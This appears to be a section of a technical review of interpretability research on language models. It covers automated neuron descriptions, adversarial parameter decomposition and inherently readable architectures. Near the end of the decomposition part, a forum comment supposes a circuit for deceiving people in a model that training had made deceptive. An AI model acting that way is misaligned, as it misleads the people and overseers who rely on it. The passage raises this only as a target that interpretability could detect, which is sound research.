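Tigges and colleagues grouped a neuron's activations by the circuit around them, to try to avoid arguments over whether two topics are related. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later neurons used the result. They then clustered these small circuits into groups, which they call modes. A neuron that fires on two very different texts has one mode if the same circuit is involved both times. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the others. Some were genuinely polysemantic, and one neuron that responds mainly to Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

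This is a better criterion than topic because it depends on what the network does with the activation, not on how a reader would classify the text. It still requires some judgement about how different two circuits must be to count as two modes.

AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in several ways. In one test, a second model used only the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

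Random text makes this test fairly easy. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. In 100,000 passages, it would pick out 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and 4,995 where it doesn't, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be right. The judge's errors may not be split so evenly, but accuracy against random text doesn't show how precise a description is. Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness in the 2023 scores, where random passages rarely included near misses.

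The simulation test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which increased the model's loss, and then supplied activations that a model had predicted token by token from the description alone. Where the neuron is strongly active, these activations reversed 73% of the increase that any such simulation could reverse. A description that named only the general topic would probably do badly, because the score depends on how strongly the neuron fires at each token.

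In the last test, a model used the neurons' descriptions to write new text, and the neurons fired more strongly on it than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This result would be unlikely if the descriptions only summarised the collected passages.

All these results depend on the text researchers start with. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) divides any interpretation of a neuron into the inputs shown to the model and the rule that turns the resulting activations into a claim about the neuron. To find neurons for the "for loop" in code, a researcher needs prompts that contain such loops and a formula for how much a neuron responds to them. Changing either can change the result. The paper also measures how each neuron behaves on ordinary code, so that a neuron that is active everywhere isn't mistaken for one that responds specifically to loops.

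A writer on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, found the Goodfire work interesting but asked which texts it rested on. People want interpretability mainly so that they can anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, and ordinary text is a poor guide to that. testingthewaters proposed repeating the tests on:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
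- nonsense and strange tokens that are known to upset models
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in later training
- attempts to get around a model's safeguards

An explanation should also, at the least, help a reader predict the model's behavior better than the prompt alone does. A description like "fires on text about Colorado" might not help when the prompt is plainly about Colorado. On scrambled text, almost everything in transcoder graphs turned into error terms. Neuron graphs have no error terms, but a neuron's description may not hold on such text.

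### From labelled neurons to an explanation

The best-known objections to Cammarata's essay are about how much would follow even if he were right. In *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.

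These comments came three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which largely address the criticism that the claim was a hunch, but not Hilton's objection. There is no agreed way to measure a percentage like Hilton's, but it is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because one can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how the model plans a proof or decides to refuse a request. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the work is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question.

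Arora and colleagues came closest to showing how interpretable neurons work together. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a question Lindsey and colleagues had used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer to the Dallas question, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those by hand into six groups.

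| Group | Neurons | Example from the automatic descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "is" when it refers to a state capital |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found with transcoder features in another company's model. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way their labels implied, while the "state" group didn't change it. One neuron, L23/N8079−, was enough by itself to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

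This is about as good as the evidence from transcoders, and it requires no extra training. But the diagram contains only 23 of 257 neurons, and the researchers had already excluded 12 others by hand. Some labels make sense only as part of a group, which a person put together after seeing the question. A neuron for words ending in "un" is not obviously about Austin, and one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a human to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to cluster them.

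The connections between neurons are even harder to interpret. In the agreement task, where the model only has to choose between "is" and "are", Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons. These have up to 500,000 possible connections on each example, and the circuit needed about 100,000 of them to keep more than 80% of the model's preference for the right verb.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons in total. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 7,600 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, and twice that to describe both poles. Language models have already written descriptions for all of them, so a catalogue of this size is feasible. A catalogue of pairs would be far larger. Each neuron can directly affect any neuron in a later layer at the same position. There are 496 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer, and each has 14,336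 × 14,336 pairs of neurons, which makes about 102 billion pairs. Attention adds more, since a head can carry a neuron's output to other positions. Most of these connections presumably matter little, but researchers would still have to identify the ones that matter.

A partial catalogue of neurons can still be useful, because some neurons can be used without knowing what the others do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed change to the model's state that the right context switches on. They picked neurons whose firing and output both fitted a topic and used them without further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding their output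 vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Researchers could find out whether neuron labels together explain the model by extending the simulation test from single neurons to a complete layer. They would replace every activation in the layer with one predicted from its neuron's description, then do the same in several layers at once. Errors of 27% in individual neurons might largely cancel, or they might build up until the model produced nonsense. Researchers could then compare the rise in loss with the rise caused by substituting a transcoder in the same place.

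## Splitting the weights of attention and MLP layers together

SAEs, transcoders and surveys of neurons all describe activations, the numbers a model computes on a particular text. Parameter decomposition describes the weights, which are the same on every text. It rewrites the weights as a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few at a time. Attention and MLP layers both consist largely of weight matrices, so one method can handle both. Researchers had used different tools for each, and those for attention had worked less well.

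### The case for weights

Goodfire, the company behind the most recent version of the method, argues that reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them. A transcoder imitates a computation, but it uses a wider layer of a different design, which can produce the right output through different steps from the original. Splitting the weights into pieces that add up to the originals keeps the model's neurons and attention heads in place, and any subset of the pieces adds up to a set of weights for the same architecture.

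*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but together they form one direction in the space of all the model's weights. Changing the weights along this direction changes the output on text that uses the fact, while removing the direction should make no difference on any other text. Researchers can therefore search for directions that the model needs only occasionally, without deciding beforehand whether a mechanism sits in a neuron, a head or a layer.

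Braun and colleagues set three conditions for a good decomposition. The components must add up to the original weights, the model must need as few of them as possible on any given input, and each must be as simple as possible. A neuron-by-neuron description meets the first condition, but they considered it needlessly long.

### From full-sized components to rank-one pieces

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on a given input. It then kept a fixed number of the top components and trained them to reproduce the model's output. In three toy models, APD recovered the known mechanisms with only small errors. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where the team then worked, reported that the method needed a lot of tuning and that some components still mixed several mechanisms.

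APD also needed a lot of memory, because every component was as large as the whole model. With 10,000 components, even a model with 28 million weights would require storing 280 billion numbers.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, took a related approach, looking for simple directions in weight space from which one can rebuild the gradients of a loss. The main line of work continued with *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025). SPD splits each matrix into much smaller pieces than APD does. It also replaces APD's gradient estimates with a trained predictor of which pieces matter, and checks the predictions by weakening the other pieces at random. SPD succeeded on toy models on which APD had failed.

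Random checks turned out to be too lenient for language models. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which adds a search for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unnecessary pieces.

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, each built from two vectors:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When the matrix acts on an activation vector x, this becomes

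Wx ≈ (v₁ · x) u₁ + (v₂ · x) u₂ + …

Each piece therefore measures how far x extends in one direction and writes a multiple of one other vector. A 768-by-3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but one piece of it can be described with 3,840 numbers. VPD can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows it to separate mechanisms in superposition.

Training repeats the following steps.

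1. The original model processes a batch of text.
2. A second neural network, the importance network, receives the activations that enter every weight matrix. For each piece at each position in the text, it predicts an importance g between 0 and 1.
3. Each piece gets a multiplier m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays at full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength, including none.
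4. The model runs again with the weakened pieces, and the KL divergence measures how far its predictions have moved from the original ones.
5. Training adjusts both the pieces and the importance network.

The loss has five terms.

| Term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changed predictions when r is random | Pieces with low importance are unnecessary on average |
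| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions when an opponent chooses r | They are unnecessary even in bad cases |
| Importance | High values of g | The model needs few pieces at a time |
| Frequency | Pieces that the model needs often | A piece doesn't combine unrelated jobs |
| Remainder | Any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its pieces | The pieces add up to the real weights |

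The frequency term discourages a single piece from doing unrelated jobs. Suppose one piece does two such jobs, each needed at 256 positions in a batch. The importance term gives a total penalty of 512 whether the jobs share a piece or have one each, so it provides no reason to split them. The frequency term multiplies each piece's count by roughly the logarithm of that count. In base 2, the penalty is about 512 × 9 = 4,608 for the combined piece and 2 × 256 × 8 = 4,096 for two separate ones, which favors splitting.

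### Two pieces that cancel

VPD tries every combination of strengths instead of removing all the supposedly unnecessary pieces together, because the effects of pieces can cancel out. In an example with invented numbers, the model gives the word "her" a score of 5, to which piece A contributes +3 and piece B contributes −3. Removing both pieces leaves the score at 5, but removing only A lowers it to 2.

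| Strength of A | Strength of B | Score for "her" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |

Removing both pieces hides their effect, but the last two rows reveal it, so VPD has to mark both as important.

Random combinations would expose this pair quickly, but they can miss a flaw spread over many pieces. Suppose 50 pieces each add 0.1 to a score and 50 others each subtract 0.1. With random strengths, most contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.3. Removing only the 50 negative pieces moves it by 5. VPD's opponent searches for such combinations by adjusting the values of r step by step in the direction that does the most damage.

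However, an opponent with complete freedom would be too strict a test. In the theoretical constructions that pack many circuits into one network, inactive circuits add a little noise to the active ones, and most of this noise cancels. The opponent could ruin the output by removing only the circuits whose noise is negative, even though the model isn't using any of them. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the opponent use the same values of r on every text in a batch, so it has to find flaws that affect many texts.

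### The decomposition of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to their four-layer model with 67 million weights, which they had trained on the Pile, a broad collection of text. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the table of token vectors. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these (2.1%) at each position.

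With every piece at full strength, the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.72, and the model recovers 82% of pretraining compute. This shows only that the pieces nearly add up to the original weights. Keeping just the pieces with an importance above zero recovers 12%, and the strictest cut-off recovers 8%, with a loss of 3.02.

The 12% figure applies to the same short description as the headline count of 205 pieces, so that description loses much of what the model learned late in training. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily have scored almost perfectly on this measure by training for it directly. They chose not to because pieces trained this way can score well without matching the model's computation.

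The opponent's success depends on how many steps it gets.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the opponent has made the model far worse than uniform guessing, using only changes that should hardly matter according to the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robustness is achievable, though they don't want complete robustness, for the reason above.

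The pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. In one test, a language model had to pick out the one passage where a piece was not important from several where it was. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way when only importances above 0.1 were counted.

The method was less consistent from one run to the next. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it with different random seeds and matched each vector in one run with its closest counterpart in another. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. For complete rank-one pieces, it was 0.28. They suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. That is possible, but it weakens the claim that any one set of pieces is the model's true list of mechanisms.

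### A match shared by several heads

Each layer of this model has six attention heads, whose query matrices sit side by side in one larger matrix. A piece of that matrix reads one direction from the residual stream and can write to the queries of all six heads, and the same is true of keys. An attention score then splits into one term for each pair of a query piece q and a key piece k:

score(x, y) = Σ (v_q · x)(v_k · y) w_qk

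w_qk comes from the weights and depends on the head and the distance between the two words. The second attention layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs. That is far fewer than the trillions of possible feature pairs in a large dictionary, but the model is also much smaller.

One query piece and one key piece largely account for how the layer attends to recent words. Both are important on nearly every token (96.7% for the query piece and 99.8% for the key piece), and they interact most strongly over short distances. One head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others also attend to it. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query piece, attention to recent words dropped sharply in all of these heads. Ablating any other query piece had no visible effect on this attention.

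The heads' OV circuits mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, though the evidence for this is weak. This suggests that the heads use the same rule to choose which tokens to attend to, but copy different information from them. A single head can read only 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads together can carry more. These findings don't establish attention superposition, a term Bushnaq and colleagues reserve for layers that perform more functions than they have heads.

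Another query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". The importance network usually marks this piece as necessary only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because a query has no effect on attention without a matching key. The resulting detector for phrases like "it is" is crude and sometimes attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Tracing "The princess lost her crown"

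After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the trained pieces fixed and searched for the smallest set that preserved this prediction, again with an opponent weakening the other pieces. The set they found contained 150 pieces. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each piece influenced the others, and traced the two largest contributions to "her" back to the words of the prompt.

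One path starts at "princess", where two pieces in the first MLP layer detect that the word is female. The last attention layer carries this information to the position of "lost", where it makes "her" more likely. Ablating the final piece on this path makes "his" the most likely word. The query and key pieces involved are active almost everywhere, so the model seems to fetch the information just because "princess" is the previous word. Graphs with frozen attention would not explain this step. The other path starts at "lost", where pieces in the third MLP layer detect a verb and make a pronoun more likely.

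A search without the opponent found six pieces, almost all of them on these two paths. By themselves, they give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model, and they also produce "her" after "The lady lost". But when the opponent could weaken the remaining pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to promote "her", but they leave out whatever normally keeps other words less likely. Without this test, many researchers would accept them as a successful explanation. Even the set of 150 is incomplete, since the opponent could still reduce the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues also did not try to understand all 150 pieces.

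A second example independently supports the stricter test. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Ablating certain attention pieces in the original model lowers this to 0.015. The explanation found with the opponent gives a similar probability, 0.021, when the same pieces are missing and the opponent is active. If a researcher keeps only the pieces marked as important, the probability is near 1, and they would wrongly conclude that the ablated attention pieces don't matter.

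Gradients describe influence only for the prompt they are computed on, and they can underestimate what passes through attention. A graph built from them shows which pieces influence which others but not the function that connects them, so no one can compute the model's output from the graph alone.

### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece has a clear function, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found several pieces in the third MLP layer that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. They replaced the vector that one of these pieces writes with a vector that strongly promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, with limited changes to other text.

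They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With only 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it did better than the hand edit on both measures. The researchers had deliberately chosen a task for which the model had a few dedicated pieces. The experiment shows that at least some pieces do what their labels suggest, which is more useful evidence than the labels alone.

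*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, an exploratory hackathon project, used the same decomposition to choose which part of the model to train. Performance improved when the project switched to training a single piece whose description mentioned only German.

### Transcoders under the same conditions

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on their model and replaced all four MLP layers with them at once. At the same sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting active parts. But VPD was trained to preserve the model's final predictions, which is closer to what the test measured than the transcoders' goal of reproducing each layer's output.

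They therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions too. During training, one version received the original model's activations, while the other received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the rise in loss for each version on both kinds of input. Each version's loss rose least on the kind of input it was trained on.

| Method | Original inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
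|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's advantage disappears when the transcoders' training and testing conditions match, and on original inputs the best transcoders clearly outperform it. But they fail badly under the condition they weren't trained for, because they have partly learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. A faithful copy of each layer would do about equally well under both conditions. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced one layer and by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four.

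These results suggest that the pieces VPD finds in an MLP layer depend less on the conditions of training, which matters for anyone who wants to combine explanations of several layers. They don't show that VPD describes the layer more accurately. The same decomposition also covers attention.

### Adding explanations together

Explaining what a model does on individual texts doesn't yet explain the model as a whole. For one text, a researcher might find that the model needs only pieces 1 to 200, and for another, only pieces 150 to 350. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that pieces 1 to 350 explain both texts only if switching on pieces 201 to 350 doesn't change the output on the first.

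They illustrate the danger with a deliberately useless decomposition. It gives every training text its own component, which reproduces the model's output on that text, and adds one more component so that everything sums to the real weights. The decomposition is accurate, extremely sparse and no more informative than a list of texts and outputs. Each text needs only its own component, so the decomposition would pass a test that removes all the others together. But if the components for two texts are active together, they interfere and the output is wrong. A test that can leave any combination of the supposedly unnecessary components active therefore rules this decomposition out.

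The same requirement discourages feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one general feature into many narrow ones. If VPD replaced a general piece with several specialised versions and marked only one as important at a time, the others could also switch on and make the output too large. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the maximum number of pieces from half to four times the original. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, by the measure used for this comparison. For transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

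This is a strong argument against accepting ablation results at face value, and it applies to circuits made of heads, neurons or features as much as to weight pieces. It doesn't settle how much robustness is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues propose that this should depend on what people want to do with the decomposition. For example, someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology needs its behaviour on other subjects to survive that particular ablation, but not every combination an opponent could find.

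By that standard, the collapse after 160 steps may not invalidate the decomposition, because combining the pieces needed for several texts is a much milder change than a targeted attack. A useful test would be to run the model with the combined pieces for two texts, then ten, then a thousand, and measure how the loss changes. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest having the opponent target such combinations in future versions, and say it is unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for explanations to be combined.

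Even if the sets of pieces combine perfectly, the pieces in an MLP layer's first matrix are separated from those in its second by 3,072 nonlinear neurons, each of which may respond to several pieces at once. This difficulty stopped researchers from analyzing MLP layers by hand in 2021. A rough measure of how often two pieces strongly drive the same neurons suggests that most pairs interact little, except for related pieces and a few pieces that interact with almost all the others. Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence very preliminary.

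### What a larger model would require

In the May 2026 post announcing their work, Bushnaq and colleagues described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. In the paper, they are more cautious and expect new problems to appear as models grow.

One of them is the size of the importance network. In this experiment it has eight layers and, by its published dimensions, about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose. If that ratio held, a model with 8 billion weights would need an importance network with about 150 billion. The ratio might well fall, since Bushnaq and colleagues didn't explore the network's size much, and they think a better design could make more accurate predictions.

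VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the language model. Because the importance network is so large, training it alone took roughly twice as much compute as training the language model, by the usual estimate that compute grows with weights times tokens. The opponent's repeated runs added more. Deeper models may need more adversarial steps, and several settings need careful tuning for each new model. Researchers might reduce the compute by decomposing a model only for the texts they care about, but the decomposition would then not cover the model's behaviour on other texts.

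The method also depends on different texts using different pieces. In the discussion under Bushnaq and colleagues' post, one participant acknowledged that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. Another guessed that the most important circuits are of this kind. For example, a circuit for deceiving people might be rare in ordinary text but active much of the time in a model that later training had made deceptive. One could test for this problem by training a small model to pursue several known goals on every token and checking whether VPD finds a separate set of pieces for each goal.

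## Models trained to be easier to explain

All the methods described so far are ways to better describe a model that has already been trained. Researchers can also design or train a model so that its neurons, weights or attention patterns are easier to read. They can then study the model directly instead of using a substitute that might work differently. But the readable model usually performs worse or costs more to train, and it isn't the model that people wanted to understand.

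### Softmax linear units

About six months after publishing the analysis that left MLP layers out, researchers at Anthropic tried to make neurons readable by changing the activation function. In the new design, described by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) in *Softmax Linear Units*, the layer multiplies each neuron's input by a softmax over all its neurons:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

This makes the neurons compete. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, while inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1), which have the same total, come out as (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature therefore loses most of its strength if it is spread over several neurons but very little if it has its own neuron, which should push training towards one feature per neuron.

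With this change alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. With a normalisation step added after the activation function, models with 1 to 64 layers (up to about 50 billion weights) performed as well as ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

To measure readability, raters spent one or two minutes on each of 600 neurons without knowing which kind of model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues did not know why, but suggested that neurons in a larger model may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

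The normalisation step may have allowed superposition to return. It rescales the layer's activations to a standard size, so a pattern that the softmax shrank because it was spread over many neurons becomes large again. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After normalisation, the neuron's weak activations occurred on unrelated text much more often than before. The check was informal and not blind, but it is consistent with the models regaining their performance once they could spread features over neurons again.

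The researchers later became more pessimistic about the ratings too, because a neuron that seems to respond to one thing when strongly active may respond to other things when weakly active. The method also doesn't make attention easier to explain. Still, it let the researchers interpret many neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress. For example, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

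### Forcing most weights to zero

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried constraining the weights instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept during the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The constraint applies to both attention and MLP layers, so each neuron or attention channel can read from and write to only a few places.

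To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they trained a set of on-off switches, one for every neuron, attention channel and connection point to the residual stream. Anything switched off stays at its average value. They trained the switches to keep as few parts on as possible while still reaching a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right choice. At the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model of similar ability.

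The simplest circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so positions further on attend to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's output, which determines the closing mark.

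The whole circuit has nine connections and covers both where the head attends and what it copies. Attribution graphs from the same year took their attention patterns from the original model.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the earlier text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

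The evidence for the method is weaker than these examples suggest. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. The diagram of the bracket circuit has four connections, but it omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that they judged redundant and compensated for by rescaling other parts.

It is also unclear how faithful the circuits are. Setting the discarded parts to their average values is a lenient test. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that a stricter test, which uses values from unrelated text instead, was much harder for circuits to pass. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated their main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". Bushnaq and colleagues tested their weight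 pieces adversarially because of similar doubts about ablation.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled nonzero weights from MLP layers instead of choosing tasks. They removed each weight in turn and had a language model write a short rule for when its absence mattered. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%. The table shows how many weights had a rule that held up reliably on ten new samples of text.

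| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia, 70 million weights) | 0.4% |

The comparison somewhat favours sparse models, because a dense model spreads its computation over far more weights, so removing one seldom has an effect large enough to describe. Even in the sparse models, most of the surviving weights had no reliable rule for when they matter, and the rules don't explain what a weight does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call their figures a lower bound because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meaning.

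Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Much of the difference comes from the hardware, because the nonzero weights are scattered and an H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on anything else. Gao and colleagues think that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its readability, but they have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

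### Parity bottleneck layers

Mack and colleagues looked for a less demanding compromise. They put a bottleneck in front of every MLP layer. The bottleneck rewrites the residual stream vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary and passes only that combination on, so the MLP layer can't use anything the features leave out. An SAE does something similar, but it is applied to a finished model, while this model trains with the bottleneck in place.

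Learning and storing a large dictionary for every layer would take a lot of computation and memory, so Mack and colleagues use a fixed rule to compute each feature's direction from the feature's number, written in binary. Each coordinate of the direction vector has its own subset of the binary digits. The coordinate is positive if that subset contains an even number of ones and negative otherwise. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary. A coordinate that uses the first and third digits has two ones and is positive, while a coordinate that uses the first two digits has only one and is negative. The directions have no meaning at first, so the model has to learn to use them during training.

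The bottleneck scores a first group of features, keeps the best matches, and then scores only the features linked to those, so it doesn't have to score every feature on every token. Positive and negative values of the same feature usually meant unrelated things, like the two poles of a gated neuron, so the researchers counted the two signs separately.

Mack and colleagues trained bottleneck models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion weights on 20 billion tokens each. The larger one reached a loss of 2.81. An ordinary model with the same layout reached 2.83 after 3 billion tokens, so the bottleneck model needed 6.7 times as much text. For the smaller model, the ratio was 9.4. Each token also took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long to process. They estimate that training a bottleneck model takes 8 to 14 times as long overall as training an ordinary model of similar ability.

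For a given amount of training compute, a model with these bottlenecks would perform about as well as an ordinary model trained with 7% to 12% of that compute. OpenAI's SAE recovered a similar share, 10%, at a single depth of GPT-4, although the two results come from models of very different sizes.

The bottleneck features detected known concepts better than features from SAEs trained on ordinary models, and they showed almost no feature absorption. On three standard tasks, changing the model's answer required editing fewer bottleneck features than SAE features. But automatic descriptions of the bottleneck features were less accurate.

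The bottleneck makes the inputs of MLP layers easier to read, but the MLP layers themselves are ordinary, so researchers still have to explain how their neurons combine the features. Mack and colleagues also tried bottlenecks before attention layers. The loss was similar, but the features were harder to interpret, so the team left the attention layers unchanged.

### Making attention sparse after training

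*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* modifies the attention layers of a model that has already been pretrained. Softmax never gives a word a weight of exactly zero, so every word contributes a little information. The method adds a gate, either open or closed, to every link between two positions, and the probability that a gate opens depends on the query and the key. Further training then reduces the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the loss. The pressure to close gates automatically increases when the loss is under the limit and eases when it is over.

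GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, far fewer than one per head for each position, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo, an open model with 7 billion weights, kept 0.44%. Its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, and it did about as well as before on most standard tests. Even a slight rise in loss can be equivalent to losing a good deal of training compute.

In a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's behaviour, compared with 61 in the original. Across the other tasks, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links. Attribution graphs also became simpler, with 16 times fewer pairs of positions, on average, carrying the bulk of each edge. This cut the time needed to work out how attention contributed to a graph from hours to minutes. Researchers could then examine the few remaining links to work out which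 features had set the query and key. The attribution graph analysis covered only GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo would have cost too much.

### What a readable model says about an ordinary one

| Change to the model | What becomes easier to read | Largest size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear units | Neurons in MLP layers | 50 billion weights | Almost none |
| Sparse weights | Attention and MLP layers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
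| Parity bottlenecks | Inputs of MLP layers | 1.3 billion weights | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Sparse attention | Attention | 7 billion weights | Further training and a slightly higher loss |

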